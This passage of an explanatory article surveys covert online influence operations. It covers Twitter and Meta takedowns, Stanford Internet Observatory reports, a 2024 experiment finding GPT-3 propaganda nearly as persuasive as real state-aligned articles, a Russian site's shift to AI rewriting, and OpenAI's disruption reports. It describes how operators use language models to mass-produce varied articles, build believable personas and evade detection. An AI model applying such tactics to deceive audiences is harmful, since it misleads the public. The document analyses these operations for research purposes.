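Twitter suspended at least two of the targeted accounts but later reinstated them. The digital rights group Access Now had received reports of hundreds of such complaints against Tanzanian activists before the country's 2020 election. The network's accounts had nine followers each on average, and 166 had none. The operation would rank near the bottom of a scale based on how far content travels, such as Nimmo's. Yet its effect is better documented than that of almost any other network in Grossman's work, because the researchers could see the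 suspensions and didn't have to find out whether anyone had changed their mind.

It is less clear who ran it. The operators' support for the government is not evidence that they worked for it, and private supporters could have filed the complaints. Twitter said many of the African personas had previously been Russian, which suggests the operators outsourced part of the work to a Russian-speaking country.

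### A pro-Western campaign

Nearly all the networks researchers had studied by 2022 served authoritarian governments or their allies. That August, *Unheard Voice*, a report by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, described accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The report has no individual byline, but DiResta has since said she was a co-author, and Grossman discussed it with the press.

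Twitter's data included both an openly American military messaging program and covert campaigns. Grossman counted 74 covert Twitter accounts, The Record reported. These accounts used AI-generated faces and fake news outlets and tried to start hashtags, methods similar to the IRA's. Many almost always posted in the first second of a minute, which suggests that their posts were automated.

The pro-Western campaign drew little engagement. The average tweet got 0.49 likes, and only 19 percent of the covert accounts and Pages had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared their connection to the US military. A couple of Facebook videos did draw hundreds of thousands of views, including one of an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

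Twitter named the United States and Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin" and Meta named the United States, but neither named an organization. Facebook publicly listed the managers of four of the Pages as being in France, so the country it displays can differ from the one its own investigators identify. The best clue to the sponsor was that one account posing as a person in Iraq had previously claimed to work for the US military. A month later, The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon had ordered a review of its covert online operations. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes the accounts as linked to the Pentagon.

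A network of seven newer websites seems to rely on advertising instead. Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, identified two of the sites, and DiResta found the others by following their connections. A military contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, buys Google ads for all seven. Posts from the sites' accounts on X (formerly Twitter) received more than 67 million views, probably because someone paid to promote them. One outlet received 56 million views, nearly all on its Spanish account. Its English account posted similar material but got 2,426 views from 135 tweets. Advertising evidently solved the problem of reaching people, though views are even weaker evidence of persuasion than likes.

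### How representative the networks are

All of these studies depended on what platforms had caught and were willing to share. Stamos indicated that companies other than Twitter and Meta were less willing to provide data on the pro-Western accounts, according to SC Media. The Observatory also chose which datasets to cover. Twitter gave it eight in September 2021, and its five reports covered six of them, leaving out a Ugandan network and a second IRA-linked network in East Africa. Grossman is credited on the reports on Tanzania and the RIA FAN embeds, while colleagues wrote the three on Venezuela, Mexico and China.

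Twitter described the Venezuelan network as a spam operation that supported the government and said it might have paid participants. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of Twitter Takedowns Linked to Venezuela, Mexico, Tanzania, and China* concluded that the network looked more like four or five separate groups, some of them promoting Mexican politicians. As outsiders, the researchers could question whether the accounts belonged together, but they couldn't verify any payments or establish who was behind the accounts.

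Low engagement is the most consistent finding across these networks. It held for the six that targeted the 2022 US midterms and that Twitter connected to China and Iran. DiResta reports that most of the midterm tweets got no likes, but the most successful had 31,303 engagements.

Enforcement also keeps audiences small. When Twitter removed 23,750 Chinese accounts in 2020, the Observatory noted that most had failed to gain traction because Twitter caught them quickly. Twitter also seems to have cut short the campaign against Sarraj, whereas the pro-Haftar hashtag from April 2019 had appeared more than 50,000 times. Most of the removed accounts had small audiences, but they might have grown if Twitter had left them alone. The data also don't cover operations that nobody caught, which might be the most skillful or just too obscure to notice.

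### The loss of access

Twitter released the midterm data on October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company. Cooperation with researchers soon deteriorated. In November 2023 Meta publicly named 90 accounts on X that belonged to Chinese, Russian and Iranian networks. By mid-February X had removed four of them, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms*. X suspended 81 more about 12 days after The Washington Post wrote about the delay. X may have disagreed with Meta's findings or been unable to confirm them, but the Observatory suspected that companies were sharing less information.

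The Observatory was in trouble by then. Stamos had left in November 2023, and in June 2024 the Observatory cut several jobs and Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract. The university denied that it was dismantling the program, saying that work would continue under new leadership and that the founding grants were running out. Research on child safety continued, but the election work ended.

The political fight was mainly about the Observatory's election work, which had little to do with Grossman's reports on foreign networks. The Observatory had helped found the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting in 2020 and 2022 and reported some posts to platforms. Republicans in Congress and America First Legal, a conservative group that sued the researchers in 2023, accused them of helping the government and platforms censor conservatives.

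DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replies that the platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of its reports. She writes that the State Department's center for countering foreign propaganda sent the partnership 15 relevant tips about the 2020 election and did not ask for censorship in any of them. She thus answers the charge about the center, but not the broader objection to researchers reporting Americans' posts. A court dismissed America First Legal's suit in July 2026.

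DiResta blames political pressure for the closure, while Stanford pointed to funding. Both explanations can be right, since Stamos, the Observatory's main fundraiser, cited the toll of that pressure when he left, and the legal cases cost Stanford millions of dollars.

In 2026 X announced its first public takedown in years, a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and data centers. X did not say what the rest had done, whether the 200 formed a separate campaign, or how much engagement any of the accounts got. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of the activity and found almost no audience. OpenAI had already described what looks like part of the same network and linked it to a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. Politicians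 were soon talking about 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centers, although X had connected only about 200 with the subject.

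## Using real covert propaganda to test text written by AI

Takedown data can't show whether readers believed what operators posted, but an experiment can test this by comparing people who have read propaganda with people who haven't. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with GPT-3, an early OpenAI large language model (a program that writes text in response to a prompt). Grossman and Stamos were among the paper's five authors. The experiment compared AI text with propaganda from real covert campaigns, whereas earlier studies had measured whether people found AI-written news credible.

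### Where the propaganda came from

Grossman and her coauthors compared AI-written text with six English-language articles, 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had linked to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. They called the campaigns "likely state-aligned", a weaker claim than state-backed. None of the articles came from Prigozhin's African Pages, and the readers in the experiment were Americans. Three articles were about Syria, and the others covered American drone strikes, sanctions, and a false claim that Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

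Some of the six articles may have come from an operation Grossman had studied. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), the research team's policy brief on the experiment, links its description of the campaigns to Citizen Lab's study of an Iranian operation, Endless Mayfly, and to a Stanford publication on "Potemkin think tanks". The Stanford publication is apparently the GRU white paper that the Stanford Internet Observatory published in 2019. Nearly all the GRU's social media posts concerned Syria, so a GRU outlet is a plausible source for the three articles about Syria, but the links don't tie any particular article to it.

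The authors also noted in the paper that propagandists have often recruited speakers of local languages, and that a model could let people write for an audience whose language they don't speak well. Goldstein was more explicit in an interview with Hanks (2024) in *Study*, saying that a propagandist with a language model would not need to "hire a ton of people to write content".

The experiment didn't test whether a model could have replaced the local writers Prigozhin paid in Africa. It used only English, and GPT-3 might have written much worse Malagasy. Franchising also meant the Pages had managers in harmless-looking locations, which a text generator can't supply.

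### What respondents read and rated

For each topic, the researchers gave GPT-3 one or two sentences from the original article that stated its main point. They added three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as examples of style and structure. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all, and the researchers rejected drafts only for being too short or too long. They also wrote a thesis statement for each original article, summarizing what they thought the propagandist wanted readers to believe, such as "Western sanctions have led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria".

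In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults through Lucid, a survey company that uses quotas to match the population's geography and demographics. Each respondent first rated four of the six thesis statements without reading anything about those topics, and these ratings served as the baseline. The respondent then read one article on each of the other two topics and rated those statements. Afterwards the researchers told everyone that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information.

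| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two off-topic articles | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompts and best of three articles | 52.7% |

Reading the original propaganda nearly doubled agreement with its claims, and agreement was only 3.9 percentage points lower among people who read GPT-3's text. The effects were similar across political parties, demographic groups and news habits.

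Two bad articles accounted for much of the gap in persuasiveness between the AI-written articles and the original propaganda. A person who read all 18 AI-written articles found that these two never made the intended claim. Without them, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that any remaining gap was small, though it doesn't prove that the two kinds of article were equally persuasive.

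The researchers also edited the prompts as a propagandist fluent in English might. They cleaned up the example articles and replaced the excerpt from the original, which sometimes contained errors, with their own thesis statement. With these prompts, GPT-3's articles also came close to the originals in persuasiveness.

### Why the best-of-three result is too high

The 52.7 percent figure warrants more caution because the researchers used the same survey results to pick the best of the three articles on each topic and to report how well those articles did. An article's score depends partly on who happened to read it, so luck probably raised the scores of the articles they picked.

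Suppose, with invented numbers, that three articles would each win agreement from 46 percent of the population, and that 400 people read each one. Their scores would typically miss 46 by about 2.5 points, and the highest of the three would average about 48, even though that article was no better than the others. The real articles did differ in quality, so the published figure reflects both quality and luck. Using half of the respondents to choose the winners and the other half to score them would have avoided the problem.

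The comparison was also lopsided, because GPT-3 had three attempts at each topic and the human propagandist had one. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, a newsletter review of the paper, Stafford objected that discarding the weaker articles necessarily raises the average of the rest. Stafford added that the paper's main claims don't depend on this result.

*The Disinformation Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, opened by saying that AI propaganda was more effective than human propaganda "with a bit of prodding". It attributed the nearly 53 percent to editing the prompts and discarding articles that missed the point, but the researchers had kept only the highest-scoring article on each topic. Without a survey of thousands of Americans, a propagandist would have to guess which article that was.

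### What agreement measures

Goldstein and colleagues worried that their thesis statements might have favored GPT-3. They had summarized each original's argument in a thesis statement, given GPT-3 a passage that made that argument, and then asked respondents whether they agreed with the statement. If they had misread an original, the statement would have matched GPT-3's version better than the original. The edited prompts would have made this worse because they contained the thesis statement.

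To address this, they compared the articles on other measures, asking respondents whether each article was trustworthy, whether its purpose was to report facts, whether it was well written, and whether its author's first language seemed to be English. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on all of these. They acknowledged that the originals may have been easy to match, since only 38.7 percent of respondents found them trustworthy.

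The ratings are good evidence that GPT-3's articles could pass for the kind of material already online. They don't fully resolve the worry, because even a fluent article could have benefited from a question written to suit it. Asking readers of the originals to state the main point in their own words would have been a more direct check.

Stafford doubted that the articles had persuaded people. Respondents in the control condition had read nothing about the topic, while the others had just read an article asserting the claim they were about to rate. Somebody with no opinion about medical supplies in Syria might reasonably agree because an article had just said so, without caring much either way. The survey didn't test whether the new opinion lasted or affected what anyone did.

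This objection weakens the claim that propaganda is powerful more than the claim that GPT-3 nearly matched it, because readers of both kinds of article were in the same position. The choice of topics may also have inflated both effects. Goldstein told Stanford HAI that many people know little about these foreign policy issues, and that propaganda might do less to change which candidate they prefer in a two-party election. Tomz pointed out that small effects can still matter in a close election.

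### From readers to an audience

The experiment supplied every article with readers. Real operations have to find their own, and most of the networks that platforms removed found few.

In a hypothetical example, the gap between human and machine writing matters less than whether extra articles find new readers. Suppose 5,000 Americans each read one article on a fake news site, and the survey's effects hold for them. Articles like the originals would add about 1,150 people to those who agree with the thesis, and GPT-3's would add about 955. If the model let the site publish twice as many articles, its total would rise to about 1,910 if the extra articles brought in another 5,000 readers, but stay at about 955 if the same 5,000 people still read one article each.

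The article format may make this harder. Goldstein and colleagues chose full articles to make the test more demanding, since language models tended to do worse on longer texts. But long articles had done worse for the GRU than memes had for the IRA. Goldstein told Hanks that realistic articles have limited impact on "news websites that nobody visits".

The authors also expected AI to let propagandists publish many differently worded versions of one story, which would avoid the repeated text that investigators search for. Propagandists could spend the money they saved on fake accounts and convincing websites. Some had already used AI to make fake accounts, including one with a generated profile photo in the IRA-linked network that Twitter suspended in 2021.

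### A Russian-backed site before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site before and after it began using AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists, but was part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites, largely The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced mentions of the source with its own name. On September 20 it began publishing rewritten versions. One of that day's articles contained a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Others included notes about the requested slant, such as a cynical tone toward the US government and NATO.

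The researchers analyzed 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during an earlier busy period. The researchers used that busy period as the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, which would have exaggerated the increase. They couldn't rule out other changes, such as more staff, but the timing makes AI a likely cause.

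The site also drew on a wider range of sources. It could now take a Fox News story and add the slant, or translate one from Russian state media. To measure the breadth of topics, Wack and colleagues estimated how each article's text was divided among 28 topics and calculated the entropy of that division, which is higher when the text is spread more evenly. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, though they called it almost twice as high. Because this entropy measures the mix of topics within each article, the rise is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after they controlled for mentions of Ukraine and Israel.

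The researchers tested persuasion by showing 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims, with no significant difference between them. Respondents also found the site about equally credible with either set. These findings support the 2024 result using propaganda that an operation had published, though the earlier articles were mostly copied from other outlets rather than written by the operators.

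The site's biggest success was helping to spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. This success probably had little to do with how persuasive the site's AI text was. According to Wack and colleagues, most of the other articles probably served to make the site look like a real news outlet. AI let the operators produce far more of these articles.

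### How recent operations have used AI

GPT-3 has long been obsolete. In their policy brief, Grossman and her coauthors expected newer models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's, and called for research on systems that hold conversations.

Operators have used AI for much more than writing articles. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, and found no evidence of "meaningful breakout", or spread far beyond the accounts posting the content. One group was the company team behind the posts about data centers. According to OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), the team generated comments and images that appeared to come from ordinary Americans, and also asked for code to automate logins and for help with work reports. One of these reports explained how to build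 believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts.

Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* likewise found that operations using AI still reached few real people and their output often had poor grammar or broken text. In May 2024, none of the five operations OpenAI had disrupted rated above Category Two on Nimmo's six-point Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reported that a Russian campaign promoting a supposed expert institute reached the low end of Category Three in August 2026, although most of its social media posts got few views.

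That October OpenAI gave another Russian operation a Category Five rating, the first it had given, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation ran a fake think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center, whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. In most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using ChatGPT to create campaign content, and they mainly used it to write reports to a superior. OpenAI can't see what they did with other companies' models, but on this evidence the operation still relied on local people, much as franchising had.

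An Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed at the same time comes closer to replacing hired writers. It used seven fake Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). OpenAI checked the reach of the campaigns described in the operators' reports. Campaigns that got false stories into established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).
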